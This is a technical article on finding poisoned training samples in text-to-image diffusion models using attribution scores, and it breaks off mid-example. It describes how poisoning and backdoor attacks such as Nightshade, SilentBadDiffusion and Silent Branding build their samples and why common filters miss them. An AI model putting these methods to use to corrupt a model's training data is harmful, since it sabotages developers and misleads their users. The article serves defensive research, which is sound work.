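# Detecting poisoned training samples in diffusion models with attribution scores

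## How diffusion models learn from images and captions, and what a defender is looking for

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Suppose a company trains an image generator on captioned pictures from the web, and someone slips in pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The model then produces a cat for any prompt containing "dog", such as "a dog running in snow", but handles most other prompts normally. The company wants to know which pictures caused this. Its generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and then makes new images by starting from noise. Training data attribution estimates how much each training sample contributed to a given output, so the company can use it to look for the pictures that led the model to produce a cat.

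In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model from scratch on one million captioned pictures and attacked 121 concepts with mismatched pairs of this kind. According to an automatic classifier, the model drew the wrong thing 77% of the time with 500 such pairs in the training set, and 92% of the time with 1,000. Five hundred pairs against a million is a poison rate of 0.05%, so the company must find one bad file in every two thousand. So few are enough because, on average, only 2,260 of the clean pictures had anything to do with the concept under attack, and the poison has to outweigh only those.

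### The training step

The standard form of the training step comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The training program picks an image $x_0$ from the dataset. It picks a timestep $t$ at random, with every whole number from 1 to 1,000 equally likely, and draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image. Then it mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

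The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. By step 1,000, the image's weight is below 0.01. The network receives the mixture and the timestep and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss, which training minimizes, is the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise.

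After each guess, the program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss. It gets the direction from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up. Attribution methods rely heavily on gradients because a sample's gradient records which way that sample pushed the model.

Subtracting the noise from a noisy image recovers the original, so *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as equivalent. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what it predicts to be noise until an image remains.

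Captions enter through a version of the loss that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise-predicting network, $\theta$ are its parameters, $y$ is the caption, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, captions, noise draws and timesteps. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the space of such grids is called the latent space. Shrinking each side by a factor of 8 turns a 512×512-pixel picture into a 64×64 grid. The model adds and removes noise on the compressed version $z_t$ because this takes far less computation than working on pixels. The text encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the caption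 into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Those vectors influence the image through cross-attention. For each location in the noisy image, the model computes a weight for every token in the caption, then uses those weights to average the tokens' vectors. The formula is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$ comes from the image, $K$ and $V$ come from the caption, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$, and the softmax turns raw scores into weights that sum to one.

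When a cat picture captioned "a dog running in snow" goes through this step at a late timestep, almost nothing of the cat survives in the mixture, so the caption is the best available evidence of what lies under the noise. The gradient pushes the parameters towards predictions that leave a cat once the noise is removed whenever the caption contains "dog". Correctly captioned dog pictures push the other way. Shan and colleagues argue that clean data is at a disadvantage because real captions and photographs vary so much that their gradients partly cancel, while a consistent set of poisoned samples pushes in one direction.

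The training loss is an average over timesteps and random draws of noise, and one sample has a different loss and gradient for each combination of the two. Anyone tracing that sample's contribution to the model afterwards therefore has to estimate it from many draws.

Companies seldom train a model from scratch. They more often take a model that has been through pretraining, the first long run on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller new dataset. Shan and colleagues estimate that training the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, took about 150,000 hours of GPU time and cost $600,000, which makes updating an existing model appealing. They also tested poisoning during fine-tuning. Adding 750 mismatched pairs to 100,000 new ones corrupted the target concept about 85% of the time, although the pretrained models had already learned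 each concept from nearly a million clean pictures on average. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model usually has only the fine-tuning data, so if the poison was added during pretraining, an investigator can't find it by scoring the data the company has.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

The attacker in *Nightshade* can add a small number of image-caption pairs with any content and can practise on an open model, but has no access to the company's training or deployment. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024), which studies attacks that make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture, assumes the same restriction.

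Much of the earlier work on attacking diffusion models assumed an attacker with more control. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that change the noising process so that adding a white square to the starting noise makes the model generate a fixed image chosen by the attacker. This attacker trains the model and then gives it to the victim, who may never see the training set. Without the training set, the victim has no samples to compute attribution scores for.

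The defender here has the training set and the trained model, including its parameters, but does not know which samples are poisoned. *CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly requires access to the poisoned dataset for its attribution-based defence. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise assumes that the defender has the complete training set but does not know in advance which samples are bad. To use attribution, the defender also needs a query, meaning at least one output whose causes are in question. For the company, that output is the cat. The company does not know how many poisoned pairs there are, whether "puppy" is also affected, or whether the attacker has targeted other concepts that nobody has complained about yet.

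*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who filters the data before training. This defender has no trained model, gradients or misbehaviour to examine, and cannot be sure that an attack has taken place. By contrast, a defender who uses attribution has already completed a full training run on the poisoned data and has seen the model misbehave.

### Three tasks under one name

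Writers use "backdoor detection" for very different tasks. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give two reasons why diffusion models are vulnerable: developers train them on data from open sources that may contain poison, and anyone can publish a manipulated model for others to download. A developer checking a dataset needs different tools from a user checking a downloaded model.

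The developer is responsible for flagging poisoned training samples. A detector uses attribution scores to search the dataset and returns a list of files, which the developer can remove before training again.

Flagging a triggered prompt happens at run time, typically on a model that the defender did not train. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) defines the goal as separating backdoor prompts from benign ones and locating the tokens responsible, given access to the model's internals and a limited set of benign prompts. Detectors often examine cross-attention. *T2IShield* (2024) relies on a distortion that triggers cause in the cross-attention maps. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply the attention scores by a chosen factor and measure how far the layer's output moves. The shifts tend to be small and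 smooth for benign prompts, and larger and less regular for triggered ones. With a perfect detector of this sort, the company could block the triggered prompt but would learn nothing about its dataset. Blocking would also be a poor remedy in the dog case, because the trigger is an ordinary word and blocking it means refusing to draw dogs.

Flagging a model as backdoored is a judgment about the whole model. An and colleagues do this without any training data. They reconstruct a candidate trigger from the model, add it to random noise, and check whether the resulting images are suspiciously alike. Their accuracy was close to 100% on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, but this result doesn't show whether anyone can find 500 poisoned files among a million.

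Papers classify defences differently. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts defences into "input-level" and "model-level" and puts the detection of suspect models under "input-level". *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* uses three levels, with a separate one for training, and describes defences at that level as impractical for third-party models of unknown origin. That is true of third-party models, but the company in the dog case built its own dataset, so the objection does not apply to it.

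### Measuring a detector

Suppose the training set has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are poisoned, and a detector flags 150 pairs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 70 | 9,830 | 9,900 |

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 80 out of 150, or 53%. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which comes to 0.64 and is low if either is low. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that the detector flags, here 70 out of 9,900, or 0.7%. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a detector that flags nothing would classify 99% of the samples correctly.

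When poison is rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. Across 19 attacks on models that link or describe images and text (none of them image generators), TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. If those rates held in the 10,000-pair example, it would discard about 98 poisoned pairs and 530 clean ones, for a precision near 16%. At the 0.05% poison rate in *Nightshade*, precision would fall below 1%. That may be acceptable to a developer with data to spare, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to identify the poisoned files or the person who supplied them.

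The same lesson applies to the model-level task. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports a test of PEFTGuard, a detector for poisoned LoRAs (small add-on files that adapt an image generator), on 100 files, half of them benign. PEFTGuard caught all 50 poisoned files (recall 1.00), but its precision was 0.74, which works out to 18 false alarms among the 50 benign files. When the attacks used targets that were not in the detector's training data, recall stayed at 1.00 and false alarms rose to 32.

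A filter with high recall can still leave enough poison for the attack to work. Recall measures the share of poisoned samples caught, not whether the retrained model draws dogs, which is what the company cares about. In one of the TraceGuard experiments, the filter caught 91% of the poisoned samples and the attack worked as well as before. In a follow-up control, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned samples that the filter had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed all of the poison, success fell to 1.6%.

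Two other tools measure how similar their inputs are by turning them into vectors and computing the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, the unit-length vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained to predict whether an image and a text belong together. CLIP similarity is the cosine between its vectors for an image and a caption, or for two images. A cat picture with a caption about dogs should score low. Some papers report a rescaled version from *CLIPScore* (2021), which multiplies the image-caption cosine by 2.5, so that 0.30 becomes 0.75. CLIP is also used to measure whether attacks succeed. Shan and colleagues used it to label generated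 images, and counted the attack as a success whenever the label differed from the concept in the prompt. Images from their clean models were also mislabeled up to 8% of the time by this measure, which is the baseline for the 77% above.

SSCD measures whether one image is a copy of another. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, and they designed SSCD to keep different pictures of the same kind of thing far apart. Two photographs of different tabby cats should be close under CLIP and distant under SSCD. A defender would therefore naturally use CLIP to check whether a model's output has changed from a dog to a cat, and SSCD to check whether it reproduces a protected picture.

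Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD can mistake separate photographs of one landmark for copies, that it is imprecise on images that contain only text, and that it can miss a copy that fills only a small part of a collage. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates from its large image dataset, documents false matches among images that share a template. A high SSCD score is a reason to look at the two images, and Pizzi and colleagues recommend a second check where precision matters.

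## The kinds of poisoned sample, and what simple filters catch

A person can easily spot a mismatched pair, such as a picture of a cat with the caption "a dog running in snow". Three later attacks avoid this weakness. Nightshade alters photographs of dogs so that they still look like dogs to people but resemble cats to the model. SilentBadDiffusion cuts a protected picture into parts and hides each part in a different, harmless-looking image. Silent Branding adds the same logo to many pictures and leaves their captions unchanged. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which presents another poisoning attack, calls mismatched pairs "dirty-label" poison and classes Nightshade and SilentBadDiffusion as "clean-label" poison because their captions fit their images.

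### Mismatched pairs and concept sparsity

To attack "dog", Shan and colleagues chose an unrelated destination concept, "cat". They paired captions that mention dogs but not cats with pictures that show a cat and nothing dog-like. An attacker can publish such a pair by putting the false caption in the image's alt text on a web page. Browsers display that text only if the image fails to load, so most visitors would never notice it.

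The classifier probably understated how well this attack works. Human raters put its success rate at 82% with 500 pairs and 98% with 1,000. Art styles such as cubism were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style affects the whole image, while an object fills only part of it.

Shan and colleagues use the term "concept sparsity" to mean that only a tiny share of even a huge dataset concerns any one concept. They measured this on LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, counting every noun in the captions as a concept. More than 92% of the nouns each appear in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images (240,000). Even "dog" appears in only about 0.1% of captions.

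Also counting semantically related words raises the figures from 0.049% to 0.104% for "dragon" and from 0.17% to 3.28% for "portrait". Still, more than 92% of concepts each relate to fewer than 0.2% of the images. This wider count predicted the attack's success better than the count of single words, which makes sense because pictures captioned "puppy" also teach a model what dogs look like.

The poison rate over the whole dataset is therefore a poor measure of the danger. When Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, the number of Nightshade samples needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the amount of clean data related to the targeted concept, and averaged 2% of it. For a concept with 2,260 clean pictures, that is about 45 samples.

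The 2% rule does not hold for fine-tuning. Pretraining used nearly one million clean pictures per concept, so the rule would require almost 20,000 poisoned samples, but one or two hundred Nightshade samples were enough. The poison probably competes mainly with the clean pictures in the new data. If 0.1% of 100,000 new pictures show dogs, it competes mainly with only 100 pictures.

### Nightshade

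Nightshade starts from real, correctly captioned pictures of dogs. The attacker ranks their captions by how close they are to "dog" according to an open model's text encoder, and picks some at random from the top 5,000. Next, the attacker prompts the open model with "a photo of cat" to get a set of typical cat images, the anchors. Each chosen caption comes with a photograph $x_t$, and the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to its pixels that solves

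$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x_t+\delta) - F(x^a)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\cdot\max\left(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\mathrm{LPIPS}} - p,\ 0\right)$$

Here $x^a$ is one of the anchors and $F$ is the part of the model that extracts features from images. The first term pulls the dog photograph's features towards the cat's. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes visible change only when it exceeds a limit $p$, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07. They measured the change with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to a person. Each image took about 94 seconds on one graphics card.

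The trick works because a latent diffusion model trains on the encoder's compressed version of a picture. After the change, that version resembles a cat picture's, but the caption still mentions a dog. The model therefore learns much the same thing as it would from a mismatched pair, while a person checking the dataset sees a dog with a correct caption.

Across four models, the attack succeeded 70 to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned samples and more than 84% of the time with 200. The attacker does not need to know which model the company uses. When Shan and colleagues built 200 samples with one model and trained a different one on them, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. It also still succeeded 84% of the time after they poisoned a model with 500 samples and then trained it on another 200,000 clean ones.

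The damage also spreads to related words, so an attack that makes a model draw cats for "dog" will probably affect "puppy" too. With 100 poisoned samples against one concept in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on that concept, 76% on its five nearest neighbours and 69% on the next 13. On 1,929 distant concepts the rate was 5%, no higher than a clean model's error rate.

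Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, doubt that Nightshade gives the attacker this much control. In their examples, a poisoned model draws the same cat whatever else the prompt asks for, and the attack weakens when they use many different cats as anchors. Shan and colleagues did use a different anchor for each sample, and report success rates of at least 89% on varied prompts such as "A dog in Amazon rainforest". But they counted any image that the classifier did not label as a dog as a success, so a model that always drew one memorized cat would have scored just as well. They also show a model with both "dog" and "fantasy art" poisoned that combines the two destination concepts into a cat in an impressionist style, which is hard to explain if the model only reproduces a fixed picture. The disagreement matters for attribution because a memorized cat and a newly composed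 one may have different causes in the training data.

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade, an application artists and other rights holders can use to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

### SilentBadDiffusion and its successor

The attacker in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* owns the copyright in a picture and wants a company's model to reproduce it, as evidence for a lawsuit. A company that screens its training data for protected works might find the picture, so the paper's attack, SilentBadDiffusion, never puts the whole picture into the dataset.

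A language model that accepts images first lists the picture's main elements, about five on average, and gives each a short phrase. For a cartoon creature, these might be "red eyes" and "the green plant bulb on its back". Segmentation software cuts out each element. A language model then writes new captions that each contain one of the phrases, and an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of an image, generates a new scene around the element. One poisoned sample might show a different creature with the same red eyes. If a result is too similar to the original according to SSCD, the copy-detection measure, the attacker generates it again.

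The trigger is a prompt that joins all the phrases, such as "an image with" followed by the list. A model that has learned the element each phrase describes can recombine them, and the output may then closely resemble a picture that was never in its training set.

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* counts an output as a success if its SSCD score against the protected picture is above 0.5. With 118 poisoned samples among 5,000 clean ones, 25% of the triggered images succeeded. The rate fell to 16% with 10,000 clean samples and to 1.1% with 60,000. Even a rate this low is enough for someone preparing a lawsuit, who needs only one success and can keep generating images. The attack needs more than a handful of poisoned samples. Among 10,000 clean samples, 59 poisoned ones gave a success rate of 6.9%, 36 gave 3.7%, and six gave no successes.

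The paper's title comes from a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. At a 10% poison rate, the attack's success rate rose from 18% on version 1.1 to 48% on version 1.4, then fell to 45% on version 1.5. The proposed explanation is that better models are better at combining several elements from one prompt, which the attack exploits.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, set out to make the attack work with fewer samples. Their ME attack puts two elements into each poisoned image. A variant puts in three, and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which separates an image's coarse patterns from its fine ones, to keep only the fine detail of each element. This makes the elements look less like the original. They tested all three methods with 500 clean images:

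| Poisoned samples | SilentBadDiffusion | ME, two elements | DCT variant, three elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 38.3% | 67.8% | 60.7% |
| 59 | 15.4% | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 36 | 13.9% | 54.4% | 45.4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.2% | 12.7% |

Success with six samples is striking, but six samples are more than 1% of such a small training set. The results also look noisy, since ME did better with 59 samples than with 118. It is still believable that, in general, an attacker needs to get fewer samples into the dataset when each one contains more of the protected picture.

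### Silent Branding

All the attacks so far depend on particular words in the prompt. Jang and colleagues wanted a model to put a logo into its images whatever the user typed. In a small first experiment, they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then put the toy into every image, even for the prompt "a cozy campfire scene". During training it had repeatedly had to predict the toy under the noise, and no word in the captions indicated when the toy would appear.

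To poison a dataset in this way, the attacker first trains a copy of SDXL to generate the logo. The attacker then adds a little noise to an ordinary picture and uses this copy to remove the noise, with a prompt that includes the logo. The result shows where a logo would naturally appear. A detector marks the spot, and an inpainting step draws the logo there in the style of the picture. The attacker leaves the caption unchanged. Because the attack has no trigger, a defender can't detect it by trying to reconstruct one from the model.

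This attack needs far more poison than Nightshade. In a training set of 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, the logo appeared in 10.5% of outputs when a quarter of the training images carried it, in 25.6% when half did, and in 45% when all did. Results on a set of 78 tarot cards were similar. The difference is due to concept sparsity, because a logo meant for every prompt has to outweigh the whole dataset and not just the pictures of dogs. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only into pictures whose captions mentioned a backpack, a poison rate of 5% put it in 48.5% of the generated backpack images.

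They also fine-tuned a second model on images generated by the poisoned one, and it reproduced the logo as well. Tracing the logo back through the second model's training data could therefore lead to someone who shared those images without knowing anything was wrong with them.

### What filters without attribution catch

A company would rather remove poisoned samples before training than look for them afterwards. Shan and colleagues tested several filters with 300 poisoned samples per concept. They assumed that the company knows how the attacker makes the samples, which favours the defence.

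Alignment filtering discards the pairs whose captions and images match worst according to CLIP or another alignment model. It caught mismatched pairs with 91% precision and 89% recall. On Nightshade samples, precision fell to 63% and recall to 47%. The perturbation targets the generator's image encoder, but the alignment model extracts other features, so a perturbed picture of a dog still matches the caption "dog". Shan and colleagues suggest that a company could build an alignment model closer to the generator, but they did not try it.

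A second filter discards samples on which a clean pretrained model has an unusually high training loss. It reached 73% precision and 47% recall on Nightshade. Neither filter did much to stop the attack. Removing everything one of them flagged lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5%, because the roughly 159 poisoned samples that remained were enough for it to work.

The precision figures also make both filters look better than they would be in practice. Shan and colleagues set the filters to flag 10% of clean data, and at that rate, the reported precision requires that poison made up between a quarter and a half of the test data. In a more realistic set of 300 mismatched pairs and 100,000 clean ones, the alignment filter would flag 267 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones, for a precision below 3%.

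Frequency analysis checks how common each concept is instead of examining single samples. Three hundred extra pictures captioned "dog", for example, should make "dog" more common than it was in earlier data. But concept frequencies also vary without poisoning. Shan and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from the same clean source, and on average more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two. Adding 300 poisoned samples changed the frequency of more than 91% of the attacked concepts by less than 30%. A 30% threshold would therefore flag about a fifth of clean concepts and miss nine in ten poisoned ones. Detection would be even harder in real datasets, because news and fashion change what people post.

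A company could also replace every caption with one written by a captioning model. This should work on mismatched pairs, since the new caption for a cat would mention a cat. But it lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning model described the altered dogs as dogs, just as a person would. Recaptioning also carries a risk, since *The Alignment Illusion* points to an attack that reaches the image generator by poisoning the captioning model.

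Shan and colleagues tested a filter based on gradients, which most attribution methods also use. They computed a training gradient for each sample in a dataset with 1% poison and looked for outliers. The filter found fewer than 32% of the poisoned samples while flagging 10% of the clean ones. This is only weak evidence against attribution, because an outlier detector measures how unusual a gradient is, while an attribution method estimates whether it pushed the model towards a particular output, which an ordinary gradient can also do.

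*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a much better filter for the public version of Nightshade. Anyone can download the tool and make as many poisoned examples as they like, and *LightShed* used such examples to train a detector to recognize the tool's perturbations. The detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones.

LightShed, as described in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025), trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed form, to output only the perturbation in a picture. It then measures the entropy of that output, roughly how much information it contains, and flags the picture if the value passes a threshold. Subtracting the output from the picture gives a cleaned version.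 In their own analysis, Martin and colleagues found that the perturbations from Nightshade and from Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, are regular and closely follow the content of the image, which helps to explain the high detection rate. They also found that applying both tools to one picture made the result easier to detect.

A company may therefore have little need of attribution for pictures made with the public tool. The main limitation is that LightShed needs examples to learn from, and its project page describes it as identifying known poisoning techniques. Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognize the output of several tools, but the company will have no examples to train on if an attacker writes a new tool and keeps it private. Mismatched pairs, SilentBadDiffusion samples and pictures with added logos do not contain the kind of perturbation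 these tools add.

SilentBadDiffusion is also difficult to catch even when a company knows which picture to protect and compares the training data with it. On a dataset of Pokémon images, the closest poisoned image had an average SSCD similarity score of 0.44 against the target, while the closest clean image scored 0.49. On average, the closest poisoned image ranked about 18th in similarity. Yang and colleagues' denser samples also scored below the 0.5 threshold, at 0.41 for ME and 0.47 for the DCT variant.

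Silent Branding defeats filters that judge one image at a time, because one small logo on an object such as a backpack is not suspicious. Adding a logo changed the CLIP score between image and caption by only 0.008 on average. Jang and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to pick out manipulated pictures. Both rejected few of the poisoned images, and GPT-4o rejected them about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals.

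GPT-4o did better when it saw several images together. Once it detected the manipulation in one picture in a conversation, it consistently found the logo in the pictures that followed. Joining four pictures into one image also exposed the logo in many cases, though not all. Jang and colleagues give examples but no detection rates, and they describe the method as too expensive to run on a large dataset. Still, the result makes sense, because the diffusion model learns the logo from its repetition, which is visible only across images.

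TraceGuard, a filter by Li and colleagues, also looks across the dataset but uses less computation. It compares a sample's neighbours by image with its neighbours by caption. A cat captioned as a dog would have cats as its image neighbours and dogs as its caption neighbours. TraceGuard also counts how often short pieces of text recur, which suggests a way to look for SilentBadDiffusion. If 118 samples cover five elements, about 24 captions repeat each phrase word for word, and some of those phrases are odd enough to stand out. Ordinary captions repeat phrases too, so this would produce a list of suspects at best. It would not help against Silent Branding, which leaves the captions unchanged.

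### The trace each attack should leave in attribution scores

Li and colleagues argue that attackers can disguise almost anything about their samples except the samples' combined influence on training, because without that influence the attack fails. Attribution scores estimate influence, so they target a property the attack needs. But the argument applies to the poisoned samples as a group, and how much of their influence shows up in any one sample's score depends on the attack.

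For mismatched pairs, the query is a picture of a cat that the model generated from a prompt about a dog. The poisoned samples, which are cat pictures with dog captions, should all score high because they trained the model to make this same error. Clean dog pictures trained it to draw dogs for such prompts, so they should have low or negative scores. Clean cat pictures are the likely false alarms because they taught the model how to draw a cat, but a quick check would show that their captions are correct. The same poisoned samples should also score high when the query is a cat generated from the prompt "puppy".

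Nightshade samples should score much like mismatched pairs, provided the method computes its scores through the generator's own encoder. A method that looked for training images resembling the output under CLIP would probably miss them. Nightshade should produce pictures that look like dogs but score high for a cat, which ordinary dog photographs should not do. An investigator who opens the top-ranked files may therefore see what look like ordinary dog photographs with accurate captions, and mistakenly conclude that the scores are wrong.

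SilentBadDiffusion spreads the influence across many samples. If the query is the reproduced picture, each poisoned sample accounts for one element of it, as do about two dozen others for the same element. Every score may be modest, so a rule that looks for a few very high scores could fail. Scoring regions of the output separately should reveal more, with one group of samples scoring high for the eyes and another for the plant bulb. Guo and colleagues built CopyrightShield for copyright attacks like this. The ME attack should be easier to trace, since it relies on fewer samples that each contribute more.

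Silent Branding should produce the weakest attribution signal of these attacks. Most of a generated image of a backpack on a sunny hill has nothing to do with the logo, so the highest scores for the whole image should go to training images of backpacks and hills, whether clean or poisoned. The logo's influence is spread over hundreds of training images that have little else in common. To find them, a defender would probably have to notice the logo first, then limit the query to the few pixels that show it.

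## Attribution scores: what they measure and how they are computed

In the dog example, the company's model drew a cat for the prompt "a dog running in snow". To find out whether a particular training picture contributed to this output, the company could delete that picture, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models. The second model's behavior is called the counterfactual. Retraining the model for every picture in a large dataset is impractical, so attribution methods estimate the result.

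### The experiment behind the scores

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, define influence through a number $f(z,\theta)$ that describes how a model with parameters $\theta$ handles the query $z$. A common choice is the training loss on the query. The company would add noise to the cat picture, give the model the prompt about a dog, and measure how badly it predicts the noise. If $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after retraining without sample $i$, the influence of that sample is

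$$f(z,\theta_{-i}) - f(z,\theta)$$

Papers differ on the sign convention for attribution scores. In this form, a positive score means the loss rises when the sample is missing, so the sample helped the model make the picture.

The company could also look at the images the retrained model generates. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) found that two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to generate similar images from the same starting noise. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) found that a model retrained from scratch without a random 40% of the training data still generated strikingly similar images. So if the cat disappears after the company removes a few hundred chosen samples, this is unlikely to be due to chance.

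The problem with retraining is the computing time. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, retrained a small image generator ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs. The runs took about 207 hours in total. Leaving out each photograph in turn, at roughly 20 hours per run, would take more than a century.

Even that would not settle a poisoning case. If 500 mismatched pairs taught the model to draw cats, deleting one will barely change its behavior. The company needs to know which group to delete, and there are far too many possible groups to test each one. As Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues explain in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), the practical compromise is to score each sample separately and take the highest-scoring ones as the group.

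### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out a sample with calculus. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, start from the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ training samples. They then reduce the weight of sample $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

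$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,x_n)-\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta,x_j)$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary training. With $\varepsilon=1/N$, sample $j$ has dropped out completely. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla\ell(\theta(\varepsilon),x_n)-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\theta(\varepsilon),x_j)=0$$

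Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}-\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x_j)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x_j)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If the parameters move in a straight line as $\varepsilon$ goes from 0 to $1/N$, then

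$$\theta_{-j}\approx\theta^*+\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x_j)$$

Multiplying this change in the parameters by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss:

$$f(z,\theta_{-j})-f(z,\theta^*)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(z,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x_j)$$

The score is high when the gradients of the sample and the query point in similar directions. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. In directions where the loss curves steeply, removing one sample barely changes the parameters, so the sample's score is lower.

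The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum and that removing a sample is a small change. Neither assumption quite holds for neural networks, and Georgiev and colleagues warn that such estimates can be inaccurate for them. The Hessian is also far too big to compute. For the 35.7-million-parameter model that Lin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it would have about $1.3\times10^{15}$ entries and take up roughly five petabytes.

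### TRAK, with a worked example

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the Hessian with a much smaller matrix. As Lin and colleagues restate it, TRAK first computes the gradient of the model's output for every training sample. It then multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which shrinks it from tens of millions of numbers to far fewer (Lin and colleagues use 32,768). This random projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which the score depends on.

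Write $\phi(z_i)$ for the shrunken gradient of sample $i$, and stack all of these as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The kernel matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ is the sum of each shrunken gradient's outer product with itself, and it takes the place of the Hessian. The score of sample $i$ for query $z$ is

$$\tau_i=\phi(z)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi(z_i)\;r_i$$

The factor $1/N$ drops out because the kernel matrix is a sum, not an average. The last term, $r_i$, is the residual, which for a classifier is one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A sample that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore gets a score near zero. TRAK also averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness in training. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 models for CIFAR-10.

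Suppose a model has two parameters and three training samples: two clean ones, $a$ and $b$, and a poisoned one, $p$. Their gradients are $a=(0,2)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $p=(2,0)$, and the query's gradient is $(1,0)$. Two parameters need no projection, and this example leaves out the residuals, as a common adaptation to diffusion models does. The kernel matrix is

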